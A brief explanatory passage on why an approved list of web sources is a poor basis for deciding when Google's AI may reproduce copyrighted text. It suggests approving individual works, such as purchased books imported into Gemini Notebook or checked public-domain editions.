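An approved list of sources would be difficult to apply mainly because the same text may appear on several websites. If Google allowed a match whenever one source was on the list, someone could post a copyrighted novel on their own approved site and get it exempted. If every source had to be on the list, a single unauthorised copy elsewhere could cause Google to block the rightful owner. Publication dates might help identify the original, but an author's website may be newer than the magazine that first printed the work.

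Google could avoid some of these disputes by approving individual works. In August 2026 it began letting users import certain books they own on Google Play into Gemini Notebook, its research tool. The collection has more than 100,000 titles from publishers such as Macmillan and Penguin Random House. Google can check the purchase and its arrangement with the publisher, so it doesn't have to infer the user's rights from a web address. A similar list for the API could include public-domain editions that Google had checked. This would help people transcribe old books, but it wouldn't help with private contracts.
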